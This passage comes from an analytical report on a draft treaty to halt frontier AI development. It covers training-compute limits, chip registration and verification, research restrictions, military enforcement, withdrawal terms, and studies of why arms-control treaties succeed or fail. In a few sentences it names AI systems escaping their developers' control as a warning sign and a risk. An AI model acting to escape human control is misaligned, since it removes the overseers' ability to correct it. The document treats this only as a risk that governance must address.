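The ban would have covered many models that existed when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. The draft would let people keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but would prohibit giving them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

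The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, cited as a precedent for the draft treaty, capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. Seismologists can estimate the size of a blast from another continent, but the two governments still argued about accuracy and did not ratify the treaty until 1990. No instrument can count from a distance the operations a data centre has used for training.

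The right limit is also unclear. The IAEA can say roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody knows how much computation makes a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low limit on computation because too high a limit might allow a catastrophe before anyone could lower it.

### Finding the chips

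Developers could evade a limit on training by training in secret, so the draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have that many.

The 16-chip figure follows from the training limits. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second, and half of that is a realistic speed for training. Sixteen chips would then do 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second, and would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks and the ban threshold in four years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

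| Chips at one site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authors' view of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 8 months | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 4 years | Difficult |

The sites that are hardest to find are therefore also the slowest, which gives inspectors more time to look for them. Under an appendix to the draft, the search would run from the largest sites to the smallest. Authorities would register sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with about 100 by the hundredth. The smallest groups are expected to take until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text.

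Chips that have already gone missing are a more serious problem. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to the paper. If inspectors missed one per cent of the lower figure, someone could gather those 1,000 chips in one building and complete a banned training run in 23 days.

New chips would be easier to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also from the book's website, argues that this concentration makes a halt easier than people expect. Inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their unusually large and fast memory. But China is building its own supply chain, and Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, which claims Taiwan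 as its territory. The paper suggests copying the arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

Non-parties could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This would hurt them more than the chemical convention's trade limits do, because no country can make advanced chips without access to a few suppliers. Ordinary computers may be a gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could be used to violate an agreement.

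### Checking what the chips do

A declared data centre may legally run existing models for customers (inference), but inspectors have to make sure that it is not also training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the operator record what each chip did and that inspectors check the records. The operator would then show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned training run.

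Suppose a site has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and at the speed assumed above a banned run takes about 560,000. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the chip-hours, 72,000 a month remain unexplained, enough for a banned run after about eight months. At a site ten times as large, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a banned run after 23 days. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error can hide enough plutonium for several bombs.

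To check the records, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both governments trust, though no facility for this exists yet. They could also measure a site's electricity use or network traffic, but a government that knew about the measurements could try to disguise both. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report warns that better algorithms, and training spread over many sites, will make such indirect methods less reliable.

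Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about slow connections. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could then serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. The restriction would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to check that nobody added a faster cable.

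The oldest verification methods are the most dependable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established and video inspection as relatively established. It rates location estimates based on how quickly a chip answers a trusted computer as novel. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. Nvidia already sells chips with a protected mode that could run a test on a model without revealing the model to the tester. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this protection would withstand a determined government.

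AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* concludes that governments need not wait for better devices. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies, with access to their buildings and permission to read their messages, code and computer records. This would make secret training by those companies very difficult, but it would also create a severe disclosure problem, because each country would see almost everything the other's companies know. In a discussion of the article on LessWrong, a commenter objected that security agencies would refuse to let inspectors into classified sites.

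Another possibility is a chip that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Scher and Thiergart include such inference-only chips among the technologies that governments should start developing early. If the restriction held, owners could use these chips freely, and inspectors could concentrate on other chips.

But governments would then have less reason to limit the number of inference-only chips, and a capable model running on them could do the research that the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check what an existing one is working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests automatic filters that would scan every question and answer. It adds that such research needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident that none was happening only if the filters covered nearly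 all chips. The filters would also scan medical questions, company secrets and military plans.

### Restricting research

Limits on computing power would weaken as AI methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 16 hidden chips four years to reach today would take about 18 days after four years of progress. To keep the same cap on ability, the parties would have to lower the ban from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^22 over the same period. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally unacceptable and perhaps impossible.

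The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers training across scattered sites and the design of faster AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The authors say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to keep the training limits effective.

They propose to verify the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They would also give whistleblowers and their families a right to asylum. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a small enough group to follow, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

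The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the draft treaty's main precedent, made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Most of the first nuclear secrets came from a government project, but companies and universities have published AI methods for years. The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying comparison, because the Soviet Union hid a programme with tens of thousands of employees for more than a decade, and forbidden AI research would need no fermenters and far fewer people.

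If research continued anyway, the head of the technical body could lower the training limits at once. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it, so either government could restore the old limit by doing nothing. By contrast, under the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule, a tighter limit binds even the parties that voted against it.

### Force as a last resort

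Article XII lets a party use "Protective Actions" against any state, including a non-party, if there is credible evidence that someone there is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the attacker should try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must announce its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

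An obvious objection is that this could start a war. The paper argues that governments that understood the danger would be ready to use force anyway, and that an explicit rule would deter violators and restrain attackers. It also cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

The draft also makes it easy to allege the forbidden purpose, because it counts any unauthorised training that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run could expose its country to attack, though the attacker would still have to argue that force was necessary and proportionate.

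In each precedent, a stronger country attacked one without nuclear weapons: the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges in about 2010 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. The 2025 strikes also led to the IAEA losing access to Iran's enrichment plants. A promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain China if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre. The council would review the attack afterwards, but could condemn it only if the United States agreed. The clause is a more believable threat against a small non-party, which could not strike back at either power.

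### Leaving the treaty or relaxing it

The draft has no end date. A party could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which is the wording used in the ABM Treaty and the NPT. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face protective actions after leaving.

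Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender rule goes beyond the precedents they found. It resembles the proposals that European governments made after North Korea left the NPT, and has the same weakness. A state that leaves in order to build superintelligence will want to keep its chips, and it can expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each government disable the other's data centres. These would not depend on the departing state's cooperation, but a rival could use them to shut down a country's data centres in a war.

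In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews earlier agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and finds that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He argues that an AI treaty needs such conditions because governments expect large benefits from AI and will want to know when the limits might rise.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
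|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years at first |
| If the parties cannot agree on how to relax the limits | The limits stay | They may extend for two years or end the agreement |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | Four months |
| Duty to surrender chips on leaving | Yes | None |

During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits, and the governments would have to agree to them. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. Finke leaves the details open because each simple test has a flaw. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident. A clean record with small models would be weak evidence about larger ones. A council of experts might judge better, but governments could disagree with it about which risks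 matter most.

The notice periods differ because they are meant to protect different states. Finke assumes that a country outside the agreement might start to catch up, and that a party must be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He chose four months because builders have completed a large data centre in as little as that. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues want to protect the states that remain, and need the one-year notice period to dismantle the departing state's equipment. Four months' notice without dismantling would be a poor safeguard, since a party with 10,000 idle chips could pass the training limit two days after it left.

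Finke's fixed term would make the agreement easier to sign, because a doubtful government would be committing itself for five years rather than decades. But if the parties agreed on neither new conditions nor an extension, the limits would end, as New START's did. A large party could therefore end them by refusing every proposal. Under the MIRI draft, the same refusal would leave the limits in force.

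### Limits that wait for a warning

Governments could also sign a treaty now whose limits take effect only when a sign of danger appears, such as an AI system that can do most AI research by itself or one that escapes its developer's control. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* discusses such tripwires. A conditional treaty would require little of governments at first, so those that doubt the danger might accept it.

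Scher and colleagues object that no test reliably shows when a dangerous ability will appear. If the warning came after somebody had trained the dangerous model, inspectors would have to control its use as well as further training, and more chips would have spread. The MIRI draft allows 120 days just to register and gather the chips, so a conditional treaty that left this until after the warning would start months late. Its parties would do better to register chips and train inspectors immediately, and postpone only the limits.

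They would also have to decide who declares that the sign has appeared. If every party must agree, the country with the leading company can delay the limits. Under a rule modeled on the Iran deal's snapback, any party could report the sign, and the limits would begin after thirty days unless the parties voted to stop them.

A simpler version would require each side to destroy an agreed share of its AI chips when models reached a certain level. Inspectors could watch the destruction, as they did with missiles under the INF Treaty. Unlike surplus warheads, old chips still earn money. Neither side could tell whether the other had destroyed its full share unless it knew how many chips the other had to begin with.

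### Limits on ability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, which is trying to build the kind of system the MIRI draft would ban, proposed its own limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested limiting how far AI may surpass people, and said the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. At the first, they would have to show above all that they could still monitor what their models were doing.

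OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. But the score depends on the test text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

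A limit on a model's abilities would address the danger more directly than a limit on computation, and it would not become outdated as algorithms improved. But a developer has to train a model before measuring its abilities, while inspectors can count chips before a training run starts.

OpenAI's plan does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company argues that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones, and says its own pause in September had a "real competitive cost". This is a good argument for binding rules, because any company that ignored a voluntary standard would still gain the same advantage. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

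Hours earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had presented proposals for legislation on the pace of the most advanced AI development, InfoCom reports. A national law could bind American companies without waiting for China, but not Chinese companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also recommends starting in the United States and moving to an international arrangement as early as possible. One method it discusses is limiting the computing power that companies use to develop new models, while letting them use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Such a rule would slow progress without stopping it, and inspectors could use the same accounting as for the MIRI draft.

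### The price of a halt

A halt would give up the benefits that more capable AI might bring, including new medicines and faster economic growth. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars, even above the training limit. But some of the benefits might come from the general-purpose systems that the treaty forbids, and a halt of several decades would deny them to many people now alive. Whether a halt is worth that loss depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

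Critics also fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it requires them to gather AI chips in known places and monitor researchers. The paper responds that without a treaty, a company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. It suggests narrow legal powers and international oversight to guard against abuse.

They reply by comparing the treaty with the worst alternative, and say less about the power it would give to Washington and Beijing. The two council members could amend the treaty for every party without anyone else's consent. Other states could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, which the council could ignore. Non-nuclear states accepted an unequal bargain in the NPT, but their consent was necessary to extend it in 1995. Governments outside the council would give up more under this treaty, mainly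 in return for the right to own and make AI chips under supervision.

The paper acknowledges that neither the United States nor China is willing to sign such a treaty today. It expects this to change if leaders come to understand the risk, and offers a possible path in six stages. In the first, the two governments would make joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. In the second, they would set up secure lines of communication, tell each other where their large data centres are, and give notice of major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test verification, and in the fourth, the treaty would take effect. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence with care.

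By late 2026 the two governments had taken a few of the early steps. They agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and announced the incident channel in September 2026. But the White House has said that its dialogue with China must not drift toward global governance, and every stage from the third onward would require some global governance.

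## What studies of many treaties find

Most clauses in the draft AI treaty rest on one or two precedents. To learn whether a kind of clause usually works, researchers have to compare many treaties. Several studies do this, with samples ranging from 29 to 234 agreements. Their results are hard to combine because the studies measure different things: whether a treaty changed behaviour, whether governments reached an agreement, how much inspection a treaty provides for, and how long it lasts.

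### The largest review

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 quantitative studies and pooled the results of 82 that gave enough detail, covering 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no statistically significant effect in the intended direction.

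The title of Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, claims more than this result supports. A study can fail to find an effect because the treaty did nothing or because the data are too thin to show what it did. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some of these treaties may simply lack rigorous study.

The method also makes it hard to say how large any effect was. To combine results on matters as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each one to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Suppose a treaty improves some outcome by 2 points and the standard error is 1, so z is 2. With four times as much independent data, the standard error falls to 0.5 and z rises to 4, even though the effect is still 2 points.

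The team compared four kinds of mechanism in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said that an enforcement mechanism provides for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Examples are financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without such a mechanism.

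This definition depends on the penalties a treaty provides for, which may have little force in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention would qualify, because its parties can suspend a violator's rights. They did so to Syria in 2021, and Assad's government still did not comply.

Weapons treaties may also have contributed little to the finding. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and both START treaties. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out the team's plan to study health and the conditions that affect it, including armed conflict. A study of whether a treaty reduced fighting fits that plan better than a study of whether it reduced stockpiles. The plan's database search ended in July 2014, two years before Fuhrmann and Lupu published their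 estimate for the NPT.

Two other findings have more than one explanation. Treaties negotiated in small forums seemed to work better, perhaps because large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it, or because small groups consist of governments that already agree. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this is because the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. But some governments change their behavior before they sign for other reasons. France and China, for example, stopped nuclear testing shortly before signing the test-ban treaty.

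The review's strangest result is that it associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If they are right, the comparison partly measures which governments joined rather than the treaty's effect. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because a government that plans to break a treaty has a reason to avoid one with penalties.

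Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. This conclusion is too strong for weapons treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, even though the only penalty for a violation was that the other side could leave.

### When a treaty needs penalties

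Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave a theoretical reason to expect enforcement to matter. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Under a deeper treaty, a state usually gains more by cheating while the others comply, so the punishment has to be larger to deter it.

Suppose a state would lose 6 units of benefit if a treaty collapsed. If the treaty is shallow and cheating gains the state 1 unit, the fear of losing the treaty is enough to deter the state from cheating. If the treaty is deep and cheating gains 10 units, the state will cheat unless it also expects a penalty of more than 4.

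Their main opponents were Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American legal scholars who argued in the 1990s that most violations are not deliberate. They held that governments break treaties because the rules are vague, because they lack money or competent officials, or because change takes time. They expected explanation and technical help to do more good than sanctions, which are costly and rarely used. The Montreal Protocol's fund fits this view well, since it paid for factory conversions that many governments could not easily have financed. The Soviet biological weapons programme does not fit it at all, because the Soviet government broke a clear rule on purpose and spent heavily to do so. The two theories thus seem to describe different kinds of violation, and the deliberate kind is the greater danger to a treaty on a decisive weapon.

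Political scientists have also argued over whether anyone can separate a treaty's effect from the selection effect. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for current trade were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments tended to accept the rule after meeting informal conditions for doing so, and that this explained much of the difference. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used matching, as Fuhrmann and Lupu later did for the NPT, and still found an effect. Their work was helped by the good deal of data that governments publish on this rule.

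### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman asked why governments so seldom agree to limit arms. Two rivals that both arm often end up no safer than if neither had, and both have paid for the weapons, so a deal should leave each better off. In their model, the main obstacle to a deal is the trade-off between transparency and security.

A deal needs enough transparency to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state learns enough to attack successfully. If detecting violations requires more transparency than the host can safely allow, no agreement can satisfy both governments, however much it would save them.

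Coe and Vaynman looked for this trade-off in three settings: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 war, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In the clearest case, Iraq's government feared that inspectors would help the United States choose targets, and the United States did bomb Iraq in December 1998, reportedly using some information the inspectors had gathered. The three cases show that the trade-off can block or damage an agreement, but not how often it mattered more than distrust, unequal power or the hope of winning the race.

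Vaynman and Volpe then asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. For each one, they judged how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Some technologies changed over time, so the list covers 29 episodes. The following table shows how many episodes had each outcome.

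| Military use is | The technology has | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few uses | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites |
| Hard to distinguish | Few uses | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish | Many uses | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish | Many uses | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones after 2006 |

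The only agreement in the last row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The agreements in the third row mostly protected secrets in one of two ways. Some, like the naval treaties between the world wars, allowed no inspectors and relied on each side's own intelligence. Others restricted where or when inspectors could go. Three of the sixteen agreements are weak evidence for the theory because the victors in a war imposed them on the losers.

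The most persuasive evidence comes from cases where the technology changed but the rival states were the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with inspections of both missile sites and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, intercontinental missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell the two apart, and in the SALT talks the United States stopped demanding inspections.

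Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites with making such deals possible. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on physical differences between the two kinds of rocket, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described them. The two explanations are hard to separate because an analyst needs both a good photograph and a visible difference to look for.

Satellites changed in the opposite direction. Early ones had few functions, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. The talks stalled in 1979, in the same months that the two governments finished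 SALT II, so bad relations alone cannot explain why they stalled. Later talks also failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could expose sensitive information.

The coding is less convincing than these histories. Vaynman and Volpe rated chemical weapons and modern biotechnology the same way, as having few military uses and many civilian ones that are hard to tell apart, but put chemical weapons in the second row and biotechnology in the fourth. If both belonged in the fourth row, it would contain a treaty with routine inspections of industry, which should hardly exist there under their theory. The prediction for the second row is also hard to disprove, because they count both the nuclear inspections and the failed missile freeze of 1964 as strong support for it.

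Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the last row. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, so an inspector would need access to that code, and governments would fear that this would expose everything else that runs on similar software. They therefore suggest that states limit what others do with AI instead of what they possess. They concede that this lets governments respond only after harm has occurred, which would be little use against a system that had escaped human control.

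Vaynman and Volpe's forecast concerns military uses of AI. A limit on training could instead apply to chips, which inspectors can count, but the data set leaves out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the technologies they left out would also have been widespread, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, and that no international agreement limits them. They add, however, that governments had little to gain from limiting those technologies, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about whether a limit on chips could work.

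### Scores for verification

In April 2026, teams at a two-day event held by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala worked with the centre's data on arms control agreements. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access had the largest weights, at 2 each. Whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover had weights of 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means had smaller weights.

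| Agreement | Score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | Collapsed |
| Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights | 36.47 | In force without the United States or Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
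| Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 | In force |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict inspection because each had as much to fear and to offer as the other.

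The scores describe only what a treaty provides for, not what happened afterwards. The Seabed Treaty has the lowest score in the table, yet nobody is known to have broken it, probably because few governments wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. The Biological Weapons Convention scores a little higher, but the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. A single score can also hide a strong clause. The Antarctic Treaty lets its consultative parties' observers go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, a freedom of access that no treaty on nuclear arsenals has allowed.

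The ranking depends partly on the weights. For example, treaty A might score 10 for the number of its mechanisms and 2 for automatic inspection, while treaty B scores 2 and 10. With weights of 2 and 1.5, A averages 6.6 and B averages 5.4, but reversing the weights puts B ahead by the same margin. Wan and colleagues sensibly let users of their online tool change the weights. They also conclude that verification is most effective when it prioritizes deep access and automatic triggers. That conclusion is plausible, but the scores cannot support it because they don't measure outcomes.

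They consider reporting duties and event-triggered inspections more feasible for AI than deep access to systems and training data. This is a judgement about what governments would accept, and their scores are not evidence that the lighter measures would catch a violator.

### How long agreements last

The four highest-scoring agreements in the table have all ended and the four lowest are still in force, which might suggest that inspection shortens a treaty's life. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis on 29 agreements, reached a similar result. It recorded whether each agreement had a body or procedure for settling disputes, any form of verification, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a provision for transferring technology.

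She used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of yes-or-no conditions that go with an outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. In her analysis, having a nuclear-armed member and having no technology transfer were necessary for a long life, while having a dispute body and having no verification were sufficient but not necessary.

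The result on verification may largely reflect the agreements' ages. An agreement from 1963 that was still in force in 2021 had lasted 58 years, while one from 2010 could have lasted at most 11. Older agreements also tend to have less verification, because the Soviet Union rarely accepted inspectors on its territory before the late 1980s. Age could therefore produce the pattern even if verification had no effect on how long agreements last.

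The coding is also coarse. The 1963 hotline agreement counts as a technology transfer because the United States supplied some of the equipment, which puts it in the same category as a promise of nuclear reactors. Budlong says that her method leaves out political changes and that a treaty's longevity does not imply compliance. A treaty can also end without anyone having failed to comply, as START I did when it expired on schedule after both sides had made their cuts.

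### Separating a clause from the reasons for it

Budlong's thesis draws on the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who argues that negotiators design agreements to fit the problem they face. They choose who may join, what the agreement covers, how far to centralise tasks, who controls decisions and how flexible the rules are. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos tested this argument on a random sample of 234 agreements, about a fifth of them on security. Her earlier work had found that only about half of agreements include provisions for settling disputes, and she argued that many agreements do not need them.

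Barbara Koremenos cites the NPT's original 25-year term as an example of deliberate design. Countries such as West Germany and Italy did not know in 1968 how the treaty would work out for them, and a fixed term let them find out before deciding whether to make it permanent. *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which she wrote with Allison Nau, treats withdrawal rules as deliberate choices too. But these rules do not always closely match the problem a treaty addresses. START I required six months' notice and New START only three, although both limited the same kinds of weapons in the same two countries.

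If Koremenos is broadly right, simple comparisons of clauses will mislead. Suppose negotiators conclude 100 treaties, half on hard problems and half on easy ones, and include inspections mostly in the treaties on hard problems. The invented results below show what could follow.

| Problem | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 of 40 succeed (50%) | 2 of 10 succeed (20%) |
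| Easy | 10 of 10 succeed (100%) | 36 of 40 succeed (90%) |
| All treaties | 30 of 50 succeed (60%) | 38 of 50 succeed (76%) |

Inspections improve the chance of success for both easy and hard problems, yet treaties with inspections succeed less often overall. A researcher who ignored how hard each problem was would wrongly conclude that inspections do harm.

Studies can just as easily overstate the effect of strict clauses, because states also accept them when they already mean to comply. Suppose inspections have no effect, and that states with no interest in a weapon comply 98 per cent of the time and tempted states 60 per cent. If nine in ten of the states that accept inspections have no interest in the weapon, compared with half of those that refuse, then those that accept will comply about 94 per cent of the time and those that refuse 79 per cent. Inspections will appear to raise compliance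 by about 15 percentage points. Real data may contain both distortions, and nobody can tell in advance which is larger.

Researchers can correct for the difficulty of a problem if they can measure it separately from the clauses. Vaynman and Volpe's two features of a technology partly allow this, since governments rarely design a rocket or a reactor to make a treaty easier. But there are too few treaties to compare many features at once. Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, more than twice the number of agreements that Wan and colleagues scored. Treaties also combine clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention introduced declarations, inspections and trade limits together, so researchers cannot tell from its overall record which of them mattered.

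A change within one treaty can be more informative, especially if the parties set its date long in advance. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001 because the 1987 text had limited them to thirteen years, partly to protect military secrets, so poor relations in 2001 were not the cause. American complaints about Russian cheating came years later, which fits the view that inspections had helped keep the treaty intact. But Russia's view of the missiles also changed over those years, as several of its neighbours acquired weapons that the treaty barred Russia from having.
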